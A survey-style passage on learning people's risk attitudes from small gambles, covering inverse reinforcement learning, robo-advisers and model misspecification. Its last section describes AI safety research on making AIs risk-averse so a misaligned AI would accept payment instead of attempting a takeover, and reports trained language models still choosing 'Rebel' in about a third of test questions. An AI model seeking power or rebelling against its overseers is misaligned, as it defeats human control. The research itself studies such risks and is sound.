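The driving game is evidence that coherent risk measures can describe caution, but not that they can guide decisions with larger stakes. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leading car better than the risk-neutral model for all ten participants, with errors between 2.6 and 22 percent smaller. The improvement was largest for the most cautious driver, who stayed about six car lengths behind. According to the model, this driver put the chance of sudden braking between 50 and 85 percent, when the true figure was 30 percent. But the penalty for a crash was always the same, so the game did not test larger stakes. Participants also had to learn the probabilities by driving, so part of what the model recorded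 as caution may have been uncertainty about those probabilities.

*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) later adapts this approach to financial questions. The method starts with a finite list of candidate descriptions of the client, each combining a cost function, which measures how bad each outcome is, with a coherent risk measure. The system designs a choice, observes what the client picks and assigns more probability to the candidates that would have picked the same. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal prove that, with enough randomly designed questions, the probability concentrates on the right candidate if it is on the list.

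The learner can attribute a refused gamble to the risk measure or to the cost function. In what the authors call the canonical setup, losing a dollar has a cost of one dollar, so the risk measure has to account for the caution, and the model predicts that a person who refuses a gamble will also refuse it when all its stakes are multiplied by the same amount. If the candidate cost functions also include curved ones, the learner may choose one of those instead, and the calibration problem can return. Its severity then depends on which curves the designer included.

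*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) extends the idea to clients who answer inconsistently because they are tired, nearly indifferent or unsure of their own preferences. Clients see a table of possible gains and losses for each of two portfolios and say which they would choose. The system then updates the probability of each candidate profile, and under the paper's assumptions, its error shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. The profiles belong to a broader family called distortion riskmetrics, which change the weight of outcomes according to their probabilities. These also satisfy positive homogeneity, so the formula ranks the two portfolios in the paper's sample question identically whether a "unit" of gain or loss is $10 or $10,000, though a real client might rank them differently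 at the larger scale.

### Value functions for gains and losses

Prospect theory places caution in the difference between gains and losses. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, brought its value function into IRL. With the reference point at zero, a gain or loss of y has the value

v(y) = k₊·y^a if y is a gain, and v(y) = −k₋·|y|^b if y is a loss

The exponents a and b set how quickly the effect of larger sums levels off, and k₋ and k₊ set the weights on losses and gains. The learner adjusts all four until the model behaves like the observed person.

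When both exponents equal 1, the coin flip requires only that k₋ be at least 1.1 times k₊. This ratio applies at every scale, so the system needs a possible gain of at least $110,000 to risk $100,000, as with the coherent measure. Any other shared exponent gives the same result, because raising the stakes multiplies both sides of the comparison by the same factor.

Unequal exponents are more troublesome. In one of their tests, Ratliff and Mazumdar simulate an agent with an exponent of 0.7 for gains and 0.9 for losses. If payoffs are measured in dollars and the loss weight is set so that this agent is just unwilling to take the $100/$110 flip, it requires a potential gain of about $792,000 to risk $100,000. The required ratio of gain to loss rises from 1.1 to 7.9 because the disutility of losses grows faster with the stakes than the utility of gains. This is milder than the calibration result,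 since some prize is always large enough, but a learner that fits the two exponents freely to small bets could still become far too cautious with a pension.

Ratliff and Mazumdar also include an "entropic" value function, an exponential curve that behaves like CARA and therefore has the full problem. Their experiments show that a designer could easily overlook this. They generated 10,000 paths through a small grid from the prospect-theory agent with exponents of 0.7 and 0.9, then fitted both kinds of function. The entropic fit was worse, with an average distance of 0.054 between the true and predicted choice probabilities, compared with 0.015 for the prospect-theory fit. But both fits reproduced the agent's most likely route. All rewards in the grid lay between −1 and +1, a range in which an exponential curve can seem like a reasonable model. The agents were simulated, so the experiment doesn't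 show which function describes people better.

Kwon and colleagues used people's choices to compare the noisy rational model with cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory that also distorts probabilities. In an online survey, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, but stopping would make them late and bring a different fine. Most people stopped even when the light had only a 5 percent chance of turning red and accelerating was the better choice on average. The prospect-theory model matched their choices more closely, with an average log error of −5.7 compared with −3.3 for the noisy rational model (lower is better). Respondents may also have stopped out of habit or respect for the law, which the fitted model had no parameter for.

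In a second study, people chose which of two towers to build from cups with a robot arm. The stable tower earned a certain 20 points. The unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80 percent of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average, a margin as small as in the coin flip. Most of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower. The prospect-theory model scored −8.7 and the noisy rational model scored −1.3, where lower is better. The noisy rational model did badly because noise alone cannot make people more likely to choose the option with the lower average payoff.

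These scores somewhat overstate how well prospect theory did. The researchers tested each model on the same choices they had used to fit it, and the prospect-theory model had several more parameters. A laboratory study with ten people provides better evidence, because the robot had to act on its predictions. Participants built the stable tower in 75 percent of trials. When the robot used prospect theory, it got in their way less and the human-robot pairs finished faster.

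Participants couldn't lose points on either tower, so loss aversion couldn't explain the caution in the second study. The model could only account for it through its curve for gains or its distortion of probabilities. Both would predict the same preference at 20,000 and 105,000 points, and with the noise setting unchanged, the predicted choices would become less random. This hardly matters for Kwon and colleagues, because their robot only needs to anticipate which cup someone will reach for. It matters much more for an adviser that uses the same fitted curve to decide how much of a client's savings to risk.

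### Automated investment advice

An investment adviser has to extrapolate in this way, and many automated ones use a single coefficient of risk aversion. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) describes the companies of that time as relying on questionnaires. Wealthfront, for example, asked clients how they would react to a large fall in the market. Such questionnaires can be unreliable. In one experiment the paper cites, six standard ones gave poorly correlated results for the same investor. But the questions did at least concern substantial losses rather than small gambles.

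Alsabah and colleagues proposed to learn from actual portfolio choices. Their system sometimes asks the client to choose from a menu of portfolios and otherwise invests according to its current estimate, since every question costs the client time. It assumes that the client makes mistakes but is right on average. In the most common version, a portfolio's score is

average return − θ × variance of the return

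and a higher θ means more caution. When a client puts 60 percent of their wealth into the shares from the pension example, the system infers a θ of 1.25. The coin flip is worth $5 on average, and this θ deducts only about five cents for risk. The system therefore wrongly predicts that the client will accept it, but its advice about the pension is sensible.

The same formula gives very bad results when θ is inferred from the coin flip. Explaining the refusal requires a θ of about 136, which implies holding 0.55 percent of the client's wealth in shares. Variance grows with the square of the stakes, so multiplying the flip by 1,000 turns the $5 deduction into $5 million, even though the bet can lose at most $100,000. At this θ, no prize can compensate for a possible loss above $551, and beyond a certain point a larger prize lowers the bet's value because it raises the variance. Even the sensible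 θ of 1.25 implies refusing every coin flip that risks more than $60,000. The menu contains only ordinary portfolios, for which the formula works reasonably well.

*PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026) has the most exposed recent design. Its adviser recommends an investment, and the client scores the recommendation before seeing how it performs and indicates whether it was too cautious or too aggressive. The system treats the score as the probability that the client would accept the recommendation. That probability falls steadily as the system's guess moves away from the client's true risk-aversion coefficient, so one exact score and the direction of the error are enough to find the coefficient. If the scores are noisy, the system needs repeated rounds.

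The coefficient is the α of CARA utility. If a share multiplies an investment by u in a good period, which has probability p, and by d in a bad one, the system invests

X = ln[p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q)] / (α(u − d)), with q = (1 − d)/(u − d)

dollars in shares. Wang and Wong note that, as usual with CARA, the amount does not depend on wealth. Imagine a client who tries the service with $1,000 and is happiest with $600 in shares. If shares rise by 26 percent or fall by 14 percent with equal probability, the system infers an α of about 0.0026. When the client then moves a $300,000 pension into the account, the system still puts $600 into shares, or 0.2 percent.

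A new score would reveal the mistake, since the client would presumably call $600 far too cautious. But the system is designed partly to reuse a learned preference without asking again. Its guarantee covers how accurately it finds α if CARA describes the client, but not whether CARA does. Wang and Wong also develop a CRRA version, which should keep 60 percent of the larger account in shares. This would be much better if the client treats a $1,000 trial and a pension alike.

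A model with more parameters can attribute cautious behaviour to causes other than risk aversion. *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (2025) estimates risk aversion together with sensitivity to trading costs and a preference for socially responsible investments. Such a model could show that a client avoided a trade because of the fee and not the risk. However, the paper's tests use artificial investors who are built to behave as the model assumes.

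*Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026) avoids most of the extrapolation. It keeps expected utility but drops the fixed formula, requiring only that the utility curve be increasing, concave and not too steep. The system finds the sum whose utility is most uncertain and asks about it. Suppose the relevant range runs from $0, with a utility of 0, to $600,000, with a utility of 1, and earlier answers put the utility of $250,000 between 0.5 and 0.8. The system then asks whether the client prefers a sure $250,000 or a 65 percent chance of $600,000. Either answer halves the range of possible utilities for $250,000.

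In this design, one refused coin flip affects only a small part of the curve, and answers about large sums determine the rest. If the client refuses small flips across a wide range of wealth but gives moderate answers about large sums, no concave curve fits all the responses, which would at least reveal the conflict. However, the design relies on hypothetical questions. Alsabah and colleagues cite evidence that people tolerate more risk in hypothetical choices than in real ones, so this adviser could err towards too much risk.

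### Which designs are exposed

The table's third column gives the smallest prize for which each system would risk $100,000 on a coin flip. Unless the first column lists other data, the system learned from the refused $100/$110 flip.

| Design | What absorbs the refusal | Prize demanded | Exposed to the calibration problem? | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARA advisers, such as that of Wang and Wong, and entropic IRL | Curvature | No prize is enough | Yes | Keeps the same few dollars in shares at any wealth |
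| Average return minus variance | Coefficient on variance | No prize is enough | Yes | Rejects any even bet that risks more than $551 |
| The same formula fitted to portfolio choices, as in Alsabah and colleagues | Nothing, since the data contain no small bets | No prize is enough | Not for ordinary portfolios | Expects the client to accept the small flip; misjudges large one-off bets |
| Risk-neutral IRL with dollar rewards | Noise | Just over $100,000 | No | Takes large risks for tiny average gains |
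| Risk-neutral IRL with a penalty for gambling | Weight on that feature | $100,010 | No, unless the reward is curved in wealth | Mistakes caution for a dislike of gambling |
| IRL with a fixed 5 percent risk measure, as in Wu and colleagues | Nothing, since the designer sets the caution | No prize is enough | No, but equally extreme | Rejects every coin flip with a possible loss |
| Coherent measures, as in Singh and colleagues, and distortion riskmetrics | Extra weight on bad outcomes | $110,000 | No | Accepts the same odds up to the loss of everything |
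| Prospect-style IRL with equal exponents | Weight on losses | $110,000 | No | Accepts the same odds up to the loss of everything |
| Prospect-style IRL with exponents of 0.7 and 0.9 | Weight on losses and both exponents | About $792,000 | Partly | Grows steadily more cautious as stakes rise |
| Flexible concave utility, as in Chen and colleagues, with questions about large sums | A small part of the curve | Depends on the client's answers | Only slightly | Inherits any bias in hypothetical answers |

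## Why small-stakes data leave large-stakes utility undetermined

The CARA learner gives its worst advice about sums far outside its data, where it continues the same exponential curve. Another designer could have chosen a different continuation that fit the observed choices just as well.

### Two curves that agree on every observed choice

Consider a second utility curve that matches the fitted CARA curve, with an α of 0.000908, between $299,800 and $300,200. Outside that range, it continues in straight lines with the slope the CARA curve has at each end. If an extra dollar is worth 1 at $300,000, it is worth e^(200α) ≈ 1.199 everywhere below the range and e^(−200α) ≈ 0.834 everywhere above it. The new curve always rises and never bends upward, so it is a valid concave utility function. Every outcome in the data lies within the range where the two curves match, so both give each observed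 choice the same probability at any noise level, and their likelihoods are equal.

Now apply the new curve to the 1 percent chance of losing $50,000. The loss costs

(e^(200α) − 1)/α + 1.199·49,800 ≈ 219 + 59,717 = 59,936

so a 1 percent chance of it costs about 599. A premium P of more than $200 costs 219 + 1.199·(P − 200), and the two are equal when P is about $517. The original curve put the premium at $44,900.

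For an even chance of losing $50,000, the prize G has to satisfy

(1 − e^(−200α))/α + 0.834·(G − 200) = 59,936

which gives a G of about $71,900. The table sets the two curves side by side, using the same share returns as the earlier pension example.

| Decision | CARA everywhere | CARA within $200, straight lines beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Lose $100 / gain $110 | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Premium against a 1% chance of losing $50,000 | $44,900 | $517 |
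| Prize needed to risk $50,000 on a coin flip | No prize is enough | $71,900 |
| Prize needed to risk $100,000 on a coin flip | No prize is enough | $143,700 |
| Shares in a $300,000 pension | $1,650 | All $300,000 |

The straight lines are no better justified than the exponential. An agent with the straight-line curve would borrow to buy more shares, and it would not become more cautious as it neared ruin. But the gap between the columns comes entirely from the designer's choice of formula.

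If utility is concave, a person who refuses to risk $100 to gain $110 must also refuse to risk $50,000 to gain $55,000. Each dollar lost beyond the first $100 is worth at least as much to them as any of those first dollars, and each dollar gained beyond the first $110 is worth no more than any of the earlier ones. For the insurance, concavity sets a minimum premium of $500, the average loss, and the refusal does not raise it. The maximum is close to $50,000, because a concave curve can be arbitrarily steep just above $250,000 of wealth. Any premium between those limits is compatible with what the learner observed.

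Like the kinked curve described earlier, the straight-line curve is consistent with the calibration theorem because it implies refusing the small flip only near present wealth. If the client became $300 richer, the straight-line curve would imply accepting the $100/$110 flip, while the CARA curve would still imply indifference. The client's choice after a pay cheque could therefore distinguish the two curves, but a learner that records the client's wealth as $300,000 throughout cannot use this evidence.

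### How many environments it takes

The same ambiguity affects sequences of decisions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, study it in the standard formal setting of reinforcement learning. In a Markov decision process, an agent in some state chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to another state with a certain probability. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the learner already knows the reward for each step, in euros for instance, and has to infer only the attitude to risk. In their model, the person follows the plan that maximises

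E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

where H is the number of steps and U is any continuous, increasing function. U applies to the total that the task pays, so it measures the utility of winnings and not of final wealth. If U is a straight line, the model reduces to ordinary risk-neutral IRL. If the environment contains no randomness, the shape of U has no effect on behaviour.

Many functions U can make the same observed plan optimal. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some environments, two of these functions fit the person's observed behavior perfectly but have no optimal plan in common once the rewards change. For example, the curves in the table agree about the small flips, but one implies refusing a flip to lose $50,000 or gain $80,000, and the other implies accepting it.

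A change in the probabilities alone can have the same effect. Two people might both refuse the even $100/$110 flip, one because the loss is exactly as bad as the gain is good, and the other because it is twice as bad. If the chance of winning rises to 60 percent, the first accepts and the second still refuses. Lazzati and Metelli also show that even when the environment stays the same, a plan that is almost optimal under one compatible function can be far from optimal under another. These proofs establish that such cases exist, but not how often a learner would meet one.

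Observing a person in more environments narrows the possibilities for U. Lazzati and Metelli prove that only one U remains if the learner sees the person's optimal plans for every possible set of probabilities and rewards, with at least three states, two actions and two steps. This condition is very demanding, and it requires seeing plans for environments that pay the largest totals on which U is defined, so the theorem offers no way to learn about large sums from small ones.

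Lazzati and Metelli also questioned 15 members of their laboratory about a five-step game with four levels. Staying on the starting level paid €30 a step, and staying on the top level paid €500. A player could give up a step's pay for a one-in-three chance of moving up, or collect double pay with a one-in-five chance of falling back. Participants said what they would do at different levels, steps and amounts already won. Ten of the 15 gave answers that depended on how much they had already won. Standard IRL models cannot represent this because they let actions depend only on the current state.

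The finding supports including accumulated money in the model, though it rests on hypothetical answers from people who knew the field. It does not show why winnings mattered, since the pattern could come from a smooth utility function or from a feeling that money just won is safe to gamble with. The algorithm that searched for a utility function worked fastest with very large steps, which Lazzati and Metelli attribute partly to the many functions that fitted a participant's answers about this one game. In simulations with several environments, much smaller steps could work best because fewer functions fitted.

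### Noise that changes who looks cautious

A learner has to extrapolate its noise model as well as its utility function. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, prove that CARA and CRRA combine badly with the usual kinds of noise. They begin with models in which

P(choose X over Y) = F(EU(X) − EU(Y))

where F is any smooth function that rises with the difference in expected utility. Logit and probit both have this form.

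Their example compares two people, Anne and Bob, who choose between a sure sum and a 50-50 lottery with the same average. An analyst fits CRRA utility to the payoffs, with normally distributed noise. Anne has a γ of 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.5, while Bob has a γ of 0.3 and a noise variance of 1. Anne is therefore more risk averse and less erratic. The table gives the probability that each takes the sure sum, first at the original stakes and then with every payoff tripled.

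| Sure sum or lottery | Anne | Bob | Anne, tripled | Bob, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8, or $4 / $12 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| $10, or $4 / $16 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| $14, or $6 / $22 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

In all three choices, Anne plays safe more often than Bob at the original stakes, but Bob plays safe more often when the stakes are tripled, even though neither person has changed.

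This happens because multiplying all payoffs by k multiplies every CRRA utility difference by k^(1−γ). Tripling the payoffs therefore increases Anne's differences by a factor of 3^0.2, or 1.25, and Bob's by 3^0.7, or 2.16. Since the noise stays the same, Bob's milder preference for safety is now easier to distinguish from it than Anne's stronger one.

With CARA, the problem appears when the same sure amount is added to every outcome. Suppose the learner fits β so that the client with $300,000 has a 90 percent chance of refusing a coin flip to lose $100 or gain $101. If the client then inherits $10,000, CARA implies the same attitude to the flip, but all utility differences shrink by a factor of about 8,800, so the predicted refusal rate falls to 50 percent. Even for a flip to lose $1,000 or gain $1,100, which the client should strongly dislike under the fitted utility function, the model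 predicts refusal only 50.7 percent of the time. Measuring utility from current wealth would prevent this error, but the error would return if the $10,000 were part of both options.

More flexible noise does not solve the problem. Sung and Wincelberg show that for two different CARA or two different CRRA functions, some pair of lotteries always produces a reversal, even if Anne's and Bob's noise have different shapes. The result also holds if the amount of noise varies from one choice to the next, as long as it does so continuously. In general, when A is more risk averse than B, reversals are unavoidable exactly when the ratio u_B″(x)/u_A″(x) has no upper limit. For CRRA, that ratio is proportional to x^(γ_A − γ_B), which grows without limit as x increases.

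An adviser that acts on the fitted utility function leaves the noise out, so it would still give Anne the more cautious portfolio. The error enters earlier, when the analyst estimates the utility functions. Sung and Wincelberg note that if the analyst had seen only the tripled choices, Bob would have come out as more risk-tolerant than Anne, even though he played safe more often. They also cite a 2017 experiment by Bruner, in which more risk-averse people were less likely to pick the riskier of two lotteries with the same average payoff. The models predict the opposite when payoffs are large enough.

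Sung and Wincelberg recommend other utility families. One is a weighted mixture of two CARA functions, where the designer sets the highest and lowest plausible α and the learner estimates the weight. This allows the more risk-averse person to choose safely more often at every scale. It still leaves a person's attitude to large losses undetermined, because the more curved function dominates the mixture for such losses, so the result depends mainly on the designer's upper limit for α.

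### A person who doubts the odds

So far, the learner and the client have agreed that the coin is fair. Whitmeyer (2025), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, drops that assumption. He repeats Rabin's exercise for a person who maximises expected utility of final wealth using their own probabilities, which the observer doesn't know. The absurd implications disappear. Refusing one bet over any range of wealth now implies refusing a second only when the second has at least as large a loss and no higher a ratio of gain to loss.

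Someone who turns down the $100/$110 flip at every level of wealth must therefore turn down $1,000 against $1,100, but may accept $1,000 against $1,101. Under Rabin's assumptions, the same person would refuse to risk $1,000 for any prize. For example, even with a linear utility function, a person who believes that tails will come up 52.4 percent of the time expects to lose on the small flip and would refuse it at any level of wealth. The coherent risk measures described earlier produce the same 52.4 percent, but a CARA learner that treats the coin as fair would attribute the refusal to curvature in the utility function.

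One objection is that experimenters usually announce the odds. Whitmeyer answers, following the statistician Bruno de Finetti, that a person's own probabilities need not match the ones they are given. That seems plausible for a lottery run by a stranger, but a client would find it harder to distrust a coin from their own pocket. Letting the client call heads or tails can also help limit this explanation. If the client's utility function is linear, they will refuse to bet on heads only if they think the chance of heads is 47.6 percent or less, and the same holds for tails. Since the two chances must add up to 100 percent, an opinion about the coin cannot by itself explain why a client refuses both bets. The client might still suspect that whoever is offering the bet will win whichever side they take.

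Suspicion of that second kind can bring the original problem back, depending on how the designer models it. Chan and colleagues include a pessimism model in which

perceived probability ∝ true probability × e^(ω·payoff), with ω below zero

so that worse outcomes seem likelier than they are. With payoffs in dollars, the refused flip gives an ω of about −0.00045. This looks like a mild distortion, since the person puts the chance of losing at only 52.4 percent. But the distortion grows exponentially with the stakes, and a larger prize makes the modelled person surer of losing. The fitted agent refuses every coin flip that risks more than about $613, whatever the prize, which is even more cautious than the CARA agent with its limit of $763. Replacing curvature with pessimism helps only if the pessimism doesn't itself grow with the sums at stake.

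### How small modelling errors grow

In all these cases, the model is *misspecified*, meaning it is wrong about how a person's choices arise from their preferences. No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so the practical question is how much a small error matters.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all possible plans identically, to 1. They prove that for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including the logit rule, an arbitrarily small change in observed behaviour can move the inferred reward by a distance of almost 1. This happens because very different rewards can produce nearly identical behaviour. A slight error about how much the person discounts the future, or about how the environment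 responds to actions, can put the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one, a distance at which the two have almost nothing in common.

An error in the noise level β is an exception, because a learner that assumes the wrong β still ranks all plans correctly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this is the only error in the logit model that preserves the ranking. If the learner only needs to identify the best plan, the person may behave in almost any way, as long as the best action is always the most likely. The person who refuses the $110 flip fails even this looser condition when the learner scores outcomes in dollars, because they usually reject the action with the higher average payoff.

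The longer paper also shows that a correct model of the person may not be enough if the learner applies the reward somewhere new. Suppose a person's choices reveal that betting on a fair coin is worth 5 to them on average. They would behave the same way whether the reward was 110 for heads and −100 for tails or the other way round. If the coin instead lands heads 60 percent of the time, the bet is worth 26 under the first reward and −16 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that the worst possible error can occur however slightly the new environment differs from the old.

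These theorems cover every possible reward function, including those under which a person would rather lose $100 than win $110. A financial adviser can rule those out, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidates might weaken some of their negative results. Still, both curves in the first table are increasing and concave, so no such check would rule them out, and their valuations of the insurance differ by a factor of almost 90.

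Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct a case in which a tiny modelling error ruins the inference, but it requires a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also prove that, under strong log-concavity, the average squared error in the reward's parameters grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Strong log-concavity roughly means that an action which becomes less attractive as a parameter rises cannot become attractive again as the parameter rises further.

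Hong and colleagues tested the idea on a computer game in which ten people steered a spacecraft to a landing pad. Many crashed because they misjudged gravity. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. Its error fell steadily as the researchers moved its model of the players from near-perfect flying towards their actual behaviour. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity mostly unexamined and assume that a single reward fits the data best. They also object to measuring errors by the distance between reward functions, since functions that are close by that measure can rank plans in opposite orders.

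The last objection matters most for an adviser. The α of 0.00091 fitted to the coin flip and the 0.0000033 implied by logarithmic utility at $300,000 differ by less than a thousandth, so the squared error is below one in a million. Yet an adviser using the first value would put $1,650 in shares, while one using the second would, by Pratt's formula, put in more than the whole pension. Hong and colleagues say that they cannot bound the loss in performance without knowing where the learner will use the reward, because some environments magnify small disagreements. For a CARA learner, a thousandfold rise in stakes has this effect.

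Mistakes about which options a person had can be as harmful as mistakes about the person. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, describes a shopper who could not properly assess a cheaper package and bought a flashier one. A robot that overlooks this concludes that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot mistakes the person's best available choice for the worst one and learns the opposite of what they want. A learner could make the same kind of mistake about a client whose employer forbids gambling.

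Simulations suggest that such errors are common enough to matter. Chan and colleagues generated small random environments and simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, pessimism and a version of loss aversion. A learner that treated these people as rational apart from noise could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess about their preferences. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias often did much better, even if it had the strength wrong. When the learner modelled the bias exactly, most kinds of biased behaviour could reveal more about preferences than perfectly rational behaviour did, except for loss aversion in the random environments.

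This is good evidence for choosing the right kind of model before refining its parameters. But in the random environments, the simulated learner picked from 64 candidate rewards, one of which was always correct, whereas a learner limited to CARA curves may have no correct candidate.

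## Tests of learned risk attitudes at larger stakes

Few people make enough large decisions to test what a learner extrapolates from their small gambles. Language models are easier to test because researchers can ask them about any sum. The most direct experiments train a model on small gambles and test it on enormous ones. These experiments come from AI safety research, where some authors want the extreme caution at large stakes that Rabin considers absurd.

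### Why extreme caution might be useful in an AI

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue for making AIs averse to risk in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They worry that a future AI may develop unintended goals and try to seize power to pursue them. Suppose such an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and sees a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. It would then cooperate only if offered more than half the universe. An AI with concave utility might settle for far less.

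Thornley and MacAskill recommend CARA utility as the ideal. Their main example has an α of 0.01 per dollar, about eleven times the value fitted to the refused coin flip. If rebellion fails, the AI gets nothing, and if it succeeds, the AI gets an unlimited sum. If the AI cooperates, it expects a 51 percent chance that humans will pay the x dollars they promised. Writing CARA utility as 1 − e^(−0.01x), which ranks gambles exactly as the earlier formula does, the AI cooperates if

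0.51·(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

This requires x to exceed 100·ln 51, so an offer of $394 is enough. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $394 is a wage of about ten cents a day. Forethought admits that such AIs "might seem a little silly".

The same features of CARA that made the pension advice bad make this deal cheap. Utility has a ceiling, so the AI values even control of the universe barely more than a few hundred dollars. Its choices between gambles also don't depend on its wealth, so it doesn't take bigger risks as it gets richer.

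Even for this purpose, α can be too high. Suppose the AI could instead steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success. With an α of 0.01, it still prefers the 51 percent chance of $394. With an α above about 0.07, it would try to steal the $10, because the likelihood of getting something would matter more to it than the amount.

A much smaller α can also work. Forethought considers a value of 0.000001, at which the AI is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. The gamble is worth $1,000.50 on average, so the risk premium is 50 cents. This AI would take the $100/$110 flip, where its risk premium is about half a cent. It is less averse to small bets than a person with logarithmic utility and $300,000 in wealth. Yet an offer of $3.94 million would keep it from rebelling, and it would never stake more than about $693,000 on a coin flip, whatever the prize.

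This doesn't conflict with the calibration theorem, which applies only to agents that refuse small bets, because this AI accepts them. An agent can therefore look almost risk-neutral at $1,000 and still be extremely cautious about vast sums.

That makes it hard to instil such caution with small gambles. With an α of 0.000001, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about an eighth of a cent less than $50, so the right answers would be practically the same as a risk-neutral agent's. With an α of 0.01, the same gamble is worth $38, which a learner can easily distinguish from $50, but an even chance of $10 million or nothing is worth only $69.

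### From $100 to astronomical sums

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned from small gambles persists at large stakes. They started with small gambles because developers can only feasibly train AIs on low-stakes gambles, while the decisions that matter for safety have very high stakes. The training questions had prizes of up to $100, and the correct answers were those a CARA agent with an α of 0.01 would choose.

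The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, and compared four methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce worked answers.
- Tie training was the same, except that some of the questions had two or three equally good options.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of answers and made the better one more likely.
- Activation steering left the model's weights alone and shifted its internal activity in a cautious direction as it answered.

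The hardest test involved sums up to 10^98 times larger than those in training. Sums that large far exceed the world economy, so the questions included an instruction to treat them as representing equally large quantities of resources. The model could choose "Cooperate", for a higher probability of a modest payoff, or "Rebel", for a lower probability of a vast one.

Before training, the model cooperated about 2 percent of the time. The rate rose to around 70 percent with supervised fine-tuning and with tie training, to 52 percent with DPO, and to 39 percent with steering. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from Google and Meta. An earlier abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reported 65 percent for supervised fine-tuning and 67 percent for tie training, and said that steering worked poorly on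 the Qwen and Google models but better on Meta's.

This is a large change from so little training data, but even the best versions took the risky option about a third of the time. An AI that would rebel about a third of the time it had the chance isn't safe, and Zhang and colleagues say the method is not yet a reliable failsafe. They also trained a reward model, which scored suitably cautious reasoning above risk-neutral or overly cautious reasoning in 99.6 percent of comparisons, though recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

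The cooperation rate is also weaker evidence about the learned utility function than it may seem. One medium-stakes question gives the model $70,000 in the bank and a choice between an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000. If the chosen gamble fails, the model loses the $70,000. The average gain is $14,280 for the first gamble and $678,800 for the second. The CARA agent still picks the first, because the loss lowers its utility so much more than any gain could raise it that only the probability of losing matters. A model could get this question right by always choosing the lower chance of ruin, without having learned anything about the utility function.

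### A written character in place of labelled gambles

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach the same preference without labelled gambles. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent, each with 8 to 13 traits. One trait reads "I am risk-averse, not timid". Every description also included the CARA formula with an α of 0.01.

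To train a model on a description, they used two copies of the model. The student copy answered open-ended questions on topics such as personal finance and charitable grants, without seeing the description. The teacher copy, which had the description in its instructions, assigned a probability to each word of the student's answer. Training then moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. None of the questions was a menu with numerical probabilities, so the training did not include the format of Zhang and colleagues' test.

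For comparison, Dhoot and colleagues applied three of Zhang and colleagues' methods to the same models. The table gives the percentage of questions at astronomical stakes on which each version made the same choice as the CARA agent. The last column is for the description that worked best for each model when the researchers changed the question format.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Tie training | DPO | Character description |
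|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.5 | 68.5 | 46.4 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 38.5 | 31.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4.0 | 63.3 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 86.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.5 | 33.5 | 86.5 | 3.5 | 96.5 |

No method works well on all four models. Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B to about 70 percent, but a larger and newer Qwen model reaches only 11.5 percent with the same method. The written description does best on Google's Gemma models and reaches 96.5 percent on the larger one.

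That last model, however, failed a different test, for which Dhoot and colleagues wrote 64 questions about gambles just favourable enough for the CARA agent to accept. The larger Gemma model accepted all of them before training and refused all of them after character training. It seems to have learned to be cautious in general, but not how cautious an α of 0.01 requires. After tie training, the same model accepted all of these gambles and still chose the safe option in 86.5 percent of the astronomical questions. It therefore followed the formula more closely, despite its lower score at the highest stakes.

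The wording of the question mattered too. When the researchers embedded the choice in a longer task, replaced the numbers with words such as "likely", or made similar changes, the character-trained version of Qwen3.8-27B chose correctly 95 percent of the time on average, compared with 46 to 50 percent for the versions trained on gambles. A test at larger stakes that uses only one format can therefore overstate or understate how well a model has learned a risk attitude.

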